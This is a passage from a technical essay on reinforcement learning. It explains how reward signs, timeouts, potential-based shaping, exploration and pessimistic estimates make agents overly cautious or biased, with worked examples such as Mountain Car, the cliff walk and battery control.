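The agent scores higher by going in a circle than by copying the expert exactly. With these rewards, the expert's route scores higher only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

The sign of the reward can also help the agent, which makes the bias easy to miss. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. They used the positive formula but replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent got the same reward for every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained directly to copy the expert's actions. A beginner on Hopper mostly needs to learn to stay upright, and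 the agent can learn that from a constant positive reward. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to imitate the expert.

The same positive formula failed on tasks where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy. Agents trained with AIRL, a related method whose rewards can be positive or negative, had the opposite problem and commonly learned to end episodes early. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most of the agent's rewards are negative, and ending the episode avoids more of them.

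Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by giving the agent a reward after the end of the episode. They added an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn the reward for that state from both the expert's and the agent's episodes. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

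The correction works less well if episodes can end in several ways. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the reward is the same after a finished task as after a failed one. *Addressing reward bias* identifies this weakness and reports that GAIL with the negative formula failed to learn its task when the environment had multiple termination conditions.

### Time limits that look like endings

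Engineers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent restarts from a new position and sees more of its environment. The agent may treat this timeout as a real ending, which can lead it to underestimate the penalties for doing nothing.

The reason lies in how many algorithms estimate values. After a step, the algorithm adds the reward $r$ it just received to its current estimate of what the next state $s'$ is worth, a technique called bootstrapping. At a real ending there is no future to add. The target for the estimate is therefore

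$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated value. If the program uses the first line at a timeout, it sets everything that would have happened afterwards to zero. In a task with a time cost, that includes all the penalties still to come.

The delivery robot again has a time penalty, no cancel option and a discount factor of 0.99, but now the 20-step limit exists only in training. In real use, the robot can wait at the depot forever. The ice is even worse, with 60 slips in 100 crossings, so crossing has an expected return of about −2.33. Waiting forever has a return of −10, so the robot should cross. But if training treats the timeout as a true ending, waiting seems to have a return of only −1.82, and the robot learns to stay at the depot. In real use it will then wait forever, which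 has the lowest return of all its options under the designer's own reward function.

When rewards are positive, the same error makes the agent overlook future rewards instead of future penalties. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, which gives a bonus for staying alive, in episodes of only 200 steps. An agent that continued to bootstrap at timeouts learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

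Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as on the textbook grid, and then the timeout should count as an ending. The agent also needs to know how much time remains, which Pardo and colleagues illustrate with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where every further step gives a reward of −1. With a limit of ten steps, the best plan is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't tell the tenth step from the first. Jumping at once would give 1 − 9 = −8, so its best policy is never to jump.

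Such an agent also misjudges the risk that an episode will end. If it stands on one square for an entire $T$-step episode, the episode ends there once in every $T$ visits, so each visit seems to carry a $1/T$ chance of ending the episode. If it always moves off that square at the start, the chance seems to be zero. The apparent harm or benefit of staying on a square therefore depends on the agent's own behavior and changes as the agent learns.

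Mishandled time limits don't always lead to caution. On the grid with two goals, an agent that treated timeouts as endings and had no clock always set off for the closest goal, even when it could not get there in time. Its value estimates mixed episodes that had enough time left with episodes that did not, so it overestimated the value of cells far from a goal. When Pardo and colleagues had the agent bootstrap at timeouts, which suits a task without a deadline, it learned to walk to the more valuable goal from anywhere. On Hopper, though, an agent with no clock and no discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for being alive.

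### Additions to the reward that change nothing

Time penalties, survival bonuses and rewards for progress towards the goal all add a term to the reward at each step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which additions leave the best policies unchanged, whatever the task.

In an example from Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle has to ride along a row of four positions to a goal with a reward of 100, and each move has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can do this forever and collect more reward than it would get for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had met the same problem in 1998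 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the agent earns for moving closer. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

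$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the bicycle gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

The theorem says that adding an $F$ of this form leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The agent receives the potential of each state when it enters and pays it back when it leaves, with the same discount both times. Everything in between cancels, and what remains is

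$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{i}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^{N}\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second term depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent's actions cannot affect it. In a discounted task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as $N$ grows if the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

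Klassen also goes through a proof from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the task with the added reward. Each action available in a state is worth $\Phi(s)$ less than before, so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The converse of the theorem is that an added reward without this form leads to a worse policy in at least one task, as slides from Brown University (2024) also explain. It may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure. The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning. A badly chosen potential can slow the agent down and waste its exploration, although the optimal policy is the same.

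When an episode ends, the term $\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish, so shaping can change which exit the agent chooses. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and chooses between two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped return is 0 + 990 = 990 for the first exit and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the second, so the agent picks the exit with no reward. It makes the same choice at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

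Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so the agent loses whatever potential it has built up on entering the last state. The rule also applies to timeouts, because an episode's last state is whichever one it stops in. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note that the rule also covers tasks where episodes can end in different states and after different numbers of steps. They also describe an earlier extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time.

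### A time cost is a refund for stopping

A constant time penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices if the agent can't change how long the episode lasts. If every episode of the delivery task lasted exactly 20 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step would subtract 2 from the return of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged. The theorem gives the corresponding result for episodes that can end early.

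We need a potential that makes the added reward equal to $-c$ at every ordinary step. A potential with the same value $K$ in every state will do. The added reward is then $\gamma K - K$, and this equals $-c$ if

$$K = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

At the last step, the agent goes from a state with potential $K$ to an ending with potential zero. The added reward there is

$$\gamma \times 0 - K = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} = -\left(c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots\right)$$

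A constant time penalty is neutral about episode length only if the last step also includes the discounted penalties the agent would have received by continuing forever. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the last step's penalty must be 10 in total. The discounted total for the episode is then 10, whether it lasts one step or a thousand.

If there is a time limit and no discounting, the last step has to include the penalty for all the steps left until the limit. The potential falls with time, from 2 at the start of the robot's 20 steps to 0 at the timeout. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, proves a version of the theorem for fixed-length tasks in which the potential changes from step to step in this way, and the final step also needs a correction in that version.

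Designers who add a time penalty rarely also penalize the steps left unused when an episode ends early, so their agents lose less by stopping early. Consider again the robot that slips on 50 of 100 crossings. Its deliveries and smashed parcels cancel out, so without a time penalty, crossing, waiting and cancelling all have an expected return of 0. If the robot loses 0.1 for each of the episode's 20 steps, whether or not it uses them, all three returns fall to −2. Under the usual penalty, it loses 0.1 only for each step it uses, so cancelling on the first step returns −0.1 and crossing in 4 steps returns −0.4, as shown in the first table of this section. The robot prefers cancelling only because the usual penalty is smaller for shorter episodes.

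When there is no time limit, we can state the size of the refund as a change in the terminal rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary time cost of 0.1 ranks policies in the same order as having no time cost and adding 9.9 to the reward for every kind of ending:

| How the episode ends | Terminal reward with a time cost of 0.1 | Equivalent terminal reward with no time cost |
|---|---|---|
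| Delivery | +10 | +19.9 |
| Cancellation | 0 | +9.9 |
| Smashed parcel | −10 | −0.1 |
| Never ends | none | 0 |

A penalty of 0.1 per step almost wipes out the difference between smashing the parcel, which carries a penalty of 10, and waiting forever. Smashing the parcel ends the episode, so the robot avoids 9.9 in later time penalties. If the designer doubles the time penalty to hurry the robot along, the avoided penalties grow to 19.8, and a robot that has found no way to deliver or cancel does better to smash the parcel on purpose.

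Conversely, a bonus for staying alive penalizes every ending. At the same discount factor, a bonus of 0.1 per step effectively subtracts 9.9 from each terminal reward, so a delivery is worth only 0.1 more than never finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues found this survival bias, and the theorem also clarifies their remedy, which is to learn a reward for the absorbing state. If that state had a reward of $-c$ per step, like every other state, its discounted total would be exactly the terminal penalty that makes a time penalty neutral. They let the discriminator learn the reward because an expert who hurries to the goal and an expert who tries not to fall over require different values.

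A time penalty is also useful because an agent that finishes early avoids the rest of it. A robot that delivers in 4 steps loses less than one that delivers in 12. If the total penalty were the same whenever the episode ended, the robot would have no reason to hurry. The wolf's designers could have kept this incentive for catching sheep and removed it only for hitting the rock. Suppose a round lasts 20 seconds and a wolf that hits the rock receives the time penalty for all the remaining seconds as well as the usual 1-point penalty. It then loses 3 points in total, while a wolf that fails to catch a sheep loses 2, and a wolf that catches a sheep early still scores higher than one that catches it late.

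An action cost can't be made neutral in this way. When the robot moves one square and comes back, the potential differences cancel if there is no discounting, but an action cost of 0.1 per move reduces its return by 0.2. A robot that stands still for the same two steps loses nothing. A penalty for unused time at the end of the episode doesn't help, because a robot that waits until the timeout has no unused time. If the 0.1 represents battery drain, the robot should weigh every move against it. If the designer added it only to smooth the robot's movement, it also makes every delivery less worthwhile compared with staying at the depot.

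## Why a learner can be more cautious than its reward function requires

A penalty for each action makes standing still the best policy when no plan earns enough reward to outweigh the penalties. But agents also learn to stand still or take long detours because of the way they learn, even when their reward function gives a much higher return for doing the task.

### A car that stops accelerating

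In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version, the agent picks an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1 at each step and loses $0.1a^2$ in reward. Reaching the flag on the hilltop gives +100, and the episode ends there or after 1,000 steps.

An agent that never accelerates has a return of 0. Full power reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, so a car that reaches the flag in 100 steps has an undiscounted return of 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, a full-power trip has a higher return than staying still if it takes no more than 239 steps. A competent driver needs far fewer, so the reward function favors driving.

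Until the agent first reaches the flag, all its rewards are zero or negative, and the only pattern in them is that gentler acceleration is penalized less. The slope of $-0.1a^2$ is $-0.2a$, which always points towards $a = 0$, so training on this data makes the agent push less hard, and it becomes less likely to reach the flag by accident. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the reward signal as deceptive for this reason. The standard version of the task, which penalizes time taken, doesn't have this problem.

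Colas and colleagues measured how often DDPG, a widely used algorithm, escapes this trap. DDPG trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the value of each action. It explores by adding random noise. The car reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22% of 1,000 trials when the noise was added to the actions, and in 42% when it was added to the actor's parameters.

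They also tried a search method that ignores the reward. It runs random policies, records where the car went and how much energy it used, and varies those policies to produce new outcomes. This method reached the flag after fewer than 4,000 steps on average, often while its policies were still essentially random. So the flag is easy to find by chance, and DDPG did worse because it was learning from the reward. The comparison is imperfect because the search method keeps one policy for a whole episode, which may suit rocking the car back and forth better than noise that changes at every step. But parameter noise is closer to the search method, and DDPG still missed the flag in 58% of the trials that used it.

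A simple remedy is to explore more at the start. Action noise that began at twice the usual strength and faded to zero worked better than constant noise, because the car found the flag more often before it learned to stop. Driving agents that learn not to move have a similar problem, with penalties for collisions instead of energy use.

Colas and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the search method's records as DDPG's first training data. On the mountain car, the combination did only slightly better than DDPG alone and worse than the search method alone. This is puzzling, because the agent had successful trips in its data from the start. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task with a reward at every step, the best combination scored 6,118, compared with 5,445 for the best version of DDPG and 2,140 for the search method.

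### Rewards that the agent finds and ignores

*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) shows how an agent can learn nothing from successful experience in its data, even on an easy task. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any move that takes it below 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the smallest step to the left is enough. There is no penalty for moving.

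DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues suspected poor exploration and changed the noise so that the agent took a completely random action 10% of the time. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor had settled on moving right at full speed, even though the agent kept reaching the reward through random actions and each round of training included several rewarded steps.

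Runs that were already stuck stayed stuck even when the optimal policy replaced the agent's own behaviour during data collection.

To see why, suppose the critic and the actor have reached

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s+a<0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(s)=0.1$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for taking action $a$ at position $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the actor's choice there. DDPG trains the critic towards the reward plus the discounted value of whatever the actor would do next. After a rewarded step the episode is over, so the target is 1, which is what the critic already has. After any other step, the agent is at 0 or to the right of it and the actor would move further right, which the critic values at 0. The target is therefore 0, which also matches. The critic has no error to correct.

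The actor doesn't change either. DDPG adjusts its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and near $a = 0.1$ the estimate is flat. The critic's estimate is higher for moving left, but the actor never uses this because its update depends only on the slope at its current action.

A run is more likely to get stuck the later the agent finds the reward. Training always succeeded when the agent found it within the first 50 steps, as happened in 63% of runs. The success rate was 96% when the agent took longer than 50 steps, and 87% when it took more than 1,600. Even without any reward, training quickly pushes the actor to one extreme or the other, so the actor may have moved too far away by the time the agent finds the reward. In about half of runs the actor drifts to the right, yet only 1% fail. Matheron and colleagues attribute the low failure rate to the neural network, which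 can't exactly represent a sudden jump from 0 to 1. The network smooths the jump, which usually leaves a slope that leads the actor back.

Two remedies quickly brought the success rate to 100%. One samples 100 actions, finds the one the critic values most and moves the actor towards it. The other is SAC, an existing algorithm whose policy chooses actions at random with learned probabilities, so training uses more than one action. The 100-action method also did better than plain DDPG on sparse-reward versions of Half-Cheetah and a robot-arm task. This suggests the same deadlock occurs in larger tasks, though Matheron and colleagues say other failures may contribute there.

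They did not test the mountain car, where the trap is slightly different. Until the car has reached the flag, its critic rates actions higher the closer they are to zero acceleration, whereas the critic of the agent on the line rates all actions equally. Comparing 100 actions wouldn't help the car at this stage, because doing nothing is the best action according to everything it has experienced. The car has to find the flag before it matters how well the algorithm uses that experience.

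### Advice that gets the car moving

A designer can also give the car a hint. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, trained another actor-critic method on the mountain car with several kinds of shaping. Each kind used potentials, so the extra rewards cancel out over time, as in the shaping theorem. They ran ten trials of each:

| Extra reward | Trials in which the car learned to reach the flag |
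|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Potential based on position | 20% |
| Potential based on state and action, look-ahead form | 40% |
| Potential based on state and action, look-back form | 100% |

In all the other trials, the car learned to stay at the bottom of the valley.

The potential based on position rises as the car gets closer to the flag, so the car loses potential when it backs away, which it has to do to build up speed.

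The other two kinds use a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that depends on the action as well as the state. It is 1 when the car pushes in the direction it is already moving and 0 otherwise, so it tells the agent how to gain speed. The look-ahead form compares the current action with the next one, and the look-back form compares it with the previous one:

$$F_{\text{ahead}} = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t,a_t)$$

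$$F_{\text{back}} = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the look-back form gives a coasting car +1 when it starts to push with its motion. The car then loses 0.01 for each step it keeps pushing, or 1.01 when it stops. Stopping therefore lowers its immediate reward by about 1, while the energy saved is worth at most 0.1, so the agent has a reason to accelerate before it has ever reached the flag.

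The look-ahead form contains the same information, but the extra reward for an action depends on what the agent does next. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of that next action can make a good action look bad. The difference between 40% and 100% is six trials out of ten, a large effect in a small sample.

*GEP-PG* gives the action penalty as $0.1a^2$, but Xiao and colleagues give it as $a^2$. With the larger penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, a full-power trip is worth making only if it takes no more than 69 steps, by the same calculation as for the goal worth 100 in the previous section. Standing still might then be close to the best policy rather than a failure of learning. Both papers used the mountain car from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test tasks, so the missing 0.1 may only be a misprint.

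### Bad luck that the learner never corrects

An agent can also become too cautious in a task where it finds the reward immediately. The delivery robot that smashed a parcel on one of its first ten crossings switched to the path, although it should have kept crossing. It would need 16 more crossings in a row without a slip before its average return from crossing exceeded the path's 8.8. If it picks a route at random on one trip in ten and otherwise takes the one that looks better, it crosses on only one trip in 20, so those 16 crossings would take about 320 trips.

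A learner corrects errors caused by good luck much faster. Suppose the robot slips on 10 crossings in 100, often enough that it should take the path instead, but its first ten crossings go well. Crossing now looks better than it is, so the robot keeps crossing, and the next few slips bring down its average reward for crossing.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They proposed that repeating what has worked could also produce risk aversion and resistance to change in people and organisations, which observers usually attribute to character or culture. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes the mechanism as a learner correcting its overestimates but not its underestimates. He extends the theory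 to learners that never entirely give up on an option but sample it less when it looks bad.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that the effect occurs in epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest learning algorithms, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to risk. Epsilon-greedy keeps the average reward from each action. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest average.

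In their example, a learner repeatedly chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0, so a risk-neutral learner would choose each half the time. If $X$ is the total the gamble has paid so far, the gamble's average payoff so far is higher than the sure option's when $X$ is positive and lower when $X$ is negative.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner gambles in 95% of rounds when the total $X$ is positive and in 5% when it is negative. Each gamble is equally likely to raise or lower the total, but the total changes 19 times as often when it is positive. A positive total therefore soon has a chance to fall below zero, where it can stay unchanged for a long time.

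We can work out the result from the theory of random walks. In the long run, the gamble looks better in a share of rounds equal to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}}$$

The square roots appear because a total that changes more often moves further from zero and takes longer to return. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total is negative about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as often as it is positive.

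| Chance of a random choice, $\varepsilon$ | Rounds in which the gamble looks better | Rounds in which the learner takes the sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 98% |

The less the learner explores, the more it favours the sure option. Haupt and Narayanan's theorem applies when $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. If the best action always gives the same reward, and the rewards of all the others are continuous and symmetric around their averages, the probability that the learner chooses the best action approaches 1. The result also holds for the gamble on +1 or −1. Their simulations suggest that symmetry isn't necessary. When every action carries some risk, the learner still prefers the less risky ones but no longer chooses one exclusively.

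This preference reduces the expected return when the gamble is better on average, but not when the two options are equally good. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble paying between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1. Epsilon-greedy eventually settles on the better action, but in their simulation the bias towards the sure option lasted a long time. The chance of a random choice in round $t$ was $1/t$, and there were three actions, so a learner that prefers the sure option would try the gamble at random only about five times in the first million rounds.

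A deep reinforcement learning agent has shown a similar preference. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to choose between a fixed reward and a variable one over 20 rounds, with new payoffs each time. They gave the agents different attitudes to risk, but the one they meant to be neutral was slightly risk-averse. They believe random exploration during training caused this, but they did not test it. The hot stove effect is another possible explanation. With only 20 rounds, even an ideal player should sometimes give up on the variable reward after a few bad draws, and it may then never learn that the draws were unlucky.

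### Two ways to correct the sampling bias

Haupt and Narayanan propose two changes to epsilon-greedy. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action, which gives more weight to rewards from unlikely choices. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the reward from a gamble is multiplied by 4.5 if the learner takes it while it looks bad, and by 1.03 if the learner takes it while it looks good. The total still changes less often when it is negative, but the changes are larger. These two effects cancel, so the learner chooses each option half the time in the long run.

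The correction works only if the learner explores enough. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, but the simulations use the correct version.) The theorem also covers only two actions, one of them with a fixed payoff, and the correction failed in a simulation with a third action.

Dividing by the full probability instead of its square root is the usual way to remove bias from an estimate, but in a simulation it made the learner prefer the gamble. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this correction gives an unlikely gamble 20 times its uncorrected weight, which is more than enough to reverse the original preference.

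The other change is to add a bonus to the estimate of any action the learner has rarely tried:

$$\text{average reward} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the learner has chosen the action in $t$ rounds, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, the learner has gambled 10 times with an average reward of −0.3 and taken the sure 0 990 times. With $\rho = 2$, the gamble has a bonus of 1.66 and a score of 1.36, while the sure option scores 0.17. The learner therefore gambles again and gets the evidence it needs. The bonus shrinks as $N$ grows, so the learner eventually stops favoring an action that really is bad.

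Haupt and Narayanan show that this correction works for any number of actions if $\rho$ is large enough. In their simulations, the learner was close to neutral with $\rho = 2$ but not with $\rho = 0.02$. But the learner then spends more rounds on actions that turn out to be bad, which matters if each trial can smash a parcel.

### Pessimistic value estimates

Some deep reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately lower their value estimates to counter overestimation, as conservative Q-learning does. TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as the training target.

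Using the lower of two critics' estimates reduces the estimated value most for actions whose values are least certain. Suppose a safe action and a risky one are both worth 0, and each critic's estimate has a random error, normally distributed and independent of the other critic's. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower of the two estimates is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below the true value. With $\sigma$ at 0.1 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one, the lower estimates average about −0.06 and −0.56, so the risky action looks about 0.5 worse although it is just as good. In practice, both critics learn from the same data, so their errors are partly shared and the gap is smaller.

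This pessimism can add to the hot stove effect when an agent collects its own data. The agent avoids an action because its estimated value is low, so it collects little new data about that action, and the estimate stays uncertain and therefore low. Pessimism makes more sense for methods such as conservative Q-learning, whose agents can't collect more data. When the agent can explore, a designer can use the lower estimate as the training target and still add a bonus for rarely tried actions when the agent chooses what to do next.

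Pessimism also doesn't prevent the deadlock on the line. Matheron and colleagues point out that TD3 updates its actor the same way DDPG does, so it can get stuck the same way.

### Keeping away from the cliff

An agent can also be cautious because it has correctly learned that it sometimes acts at random. The standard example is the cliff walk in Sutton and Barto's textbook. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right and a cliff along the ten squares between them. Each move has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. Moves are deterministic, so the agent falls only if it chooses to step off, which it occasionally does because it explores with epsilon-greedy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

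Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms on this grid. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and adjust it after every step, with a learning rate $\alpha$ that sets how far each adjustment goes. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

and SARSA uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

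Q-learning's update rule assumes the agent will take the best action from the next state $s'$. SARSA's rule uses $a'$, the action the agent actually takes there, even if it is random. SARSA is named after what its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the agent moves into a square on the edge that is ten moves from the goal. If it makes no further random moves, going right from there is worth −10, going up or left is worth −12, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113. Q-learning's target for the move into this square is −1 − 10 = −11. SARSA's target depends on what the agent does next. The agent goes right 92.5% of the time and in each of the other directions 2.5% of the time, so the average target is about −13.7. This is 2.7 points worse than Q-learning's target, mostly because of the 2.5% chance of falling, and the agent faces that chance on each of the ten squares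 along the edge.

Q-learning therefore learns to walk along the edge, which is the shortest route, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. During training, SARSA gets more reward per episode, because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off. Solving approximately for the expected return of each route shows how much the random moves matter:

| Route | Return with no random moves | Expected return with 10% random moves |
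|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row further from the edge | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

With random moves, about 22 in 100 walks along the edge end in a fall, and each fall loses the agent 100 points and sends it back to the start. A detour adds only two or four moves, so SARSA's caution is justified as long as the agent keeps exploring. If the designer switches exploration off after training, the detour protects the agent against a danger that no longer exists and loses it two to four points on every trip.

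If the designer gradually reduces $\varepsilon$ during training, SARSA's next action is increasingly likely to be the best one, so its estimates for the edge rise and both algorithms end up with the shortest path. But the agent has to keep visiting the edge while $\varepsilon$ falls. If exploration fades too quickly, the agent may never correct its low estimates from early training, like the robot that stopped crossing the ice.

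In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) treat exploration as one example of a more general situation, in which an agent may carry out a different action from the one its policy chose. A worn motor can have the same effect. They prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions. Standard SARSA takes later changes into account. Langlois and Everitt also describe a version of SARSA that ignores the changes, as Q-learning does, because it updates its estimates with the action the policy would have chosen next, even if the agent carries out a different one.

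The right choice between Q-learning and SARSA depends on whether the random moves will continue after training. If they come only from exploration, Q-learning avoids the unnecessary detour, though the robot falls more often during training. If they come from a faulty motor that the robot will still have when deployed, Q-learning will send it along the edge and it will keep falling off. SARSA's detour is then the better choice, though exploration during training may make it wider than the motor alone would justify.

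## Unused capacity in single agents and in teams

Some agents finish their task but leave much of their capacity unused throughout. The numbers in the reward function alone can cause this, as an invented example shows.

### A carrier that takes half a load

A carrier robot can hold up to four parcels and must deliver 12. Each trip takes ten steps regardless of load, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. The robot gets +100 once all 12 parcels have arrived. If it drops a load, the episode ends and it gets 0. Larger loads are harder to balance, so the robot is more likely to drop them.

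If the robot carries $k$ parcels at a time and drops a load with probability $f$ per trip, it needs $12/k$ trips, and its expected return is

$$100\,(1-f)^{12/k} - 0.1\times\frac{12}{k}$$

To keep the sums simple, the formula charges for every planned trip in full, even if a drop ends the episode early.

| Parcels per trip | Risk of a drop per trip | Trips | Chance that all 12 arrive | Expected return |
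|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 3 | 91.3% | 91.0 |
| 3 | 1% | 4 | 96.1% | 95.7 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6 | 98.8% | 98.2 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 12 | 98.8% | 97.6 |

The best policy is to carry two parcels per trip, which leaves half the space empty and takes 60 steps instead of 30. The three extra trips reduce the expected return by 0.3, but the smaller loads raise the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, which adds 7.5. Carrying one parcel at a time is hardly any safer, because 12 trips with a 0.1% risk each have about the same total risk as six trips with a 0.2% risk each.

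By the rule that trades steps against risk, three parcels become the best load at a step cost of about 0.14, and four at about 0.48. A designer who wants full loads and raises the penalty tenfold, to 0.1, will see no change at all. (If the step penalties stop when a load falls, the figure for four parcels is 0.47.)

If a step really costs the business 0.01, half loads are the right choice. If it costs 0.5, full loads are worth 76.3 and half loads 68.8, so the robot gives up 7.5 by carrying half loads.

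The all-or-nothing reward makes the robot more cautious, since a drop on the last trip also forfeits the reward for parcels already delivered. Suppose instead that each parcel earns a twelfth of the 100 points, and that after a drop the robot loses only the parcels it was carrying and continues working. It still carries two at a time at a step cost of 0.01, but a full load is now best at 0.20.

### Batteries that stay away from full

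Grid batteries are a close real-world parallel, because engineers know their capacity and train agents to charge them when power is cheap and sell the power when it is expensive. *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control* (2024) tested an agent on a simulated 100 MWh battery, with a penalty for requesting a charge or discharge that the battery couldn't carry out. Under this penalty, the agent became cautious about fully charging or emptying the battery, and it used the storage less.

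One likely reason is that the training algorithm, PPO, chooses actions partly at random. An agent that aims for exactly full will sometimes overshoot and incur the penalty, so it earns more reward on average by stopping short, much as SARSA does by keeping away from the cliff. The experimenters also kept the battery between 10% and 90% charge to slow its wear, so any measure of wasted capacity has to exclude the 20% they deliberately left unused.

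*Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022) varied the size of a penalty for charging or discharging more than the battery could take. With a small penalty, the agent attempted excessively large actions that could have damaged the battery. As the penalty grew, these attempts became rarer and the average reward rose, but past a certain point the agent became so passive that profits fell. The paper used a scale factor of 100 as a compromise.

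A battery can also sit idle because the agent learned badly. In *Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies* (2024), an agent bought power at about €130 per MWh between 8:15 and 8:30, then did nothing until 10:00, although the price mostly stayed near €70 and sometimes fell to −€20. After the researchers corrected the policy, the battery charged from 8:00 to 10:00 and made more profit because it had more energy to sell when prices rose. The uncorrected policy also sold power in some situations at prices below −€400, which means paying someone to take it, so it looks more erratic than cautious.

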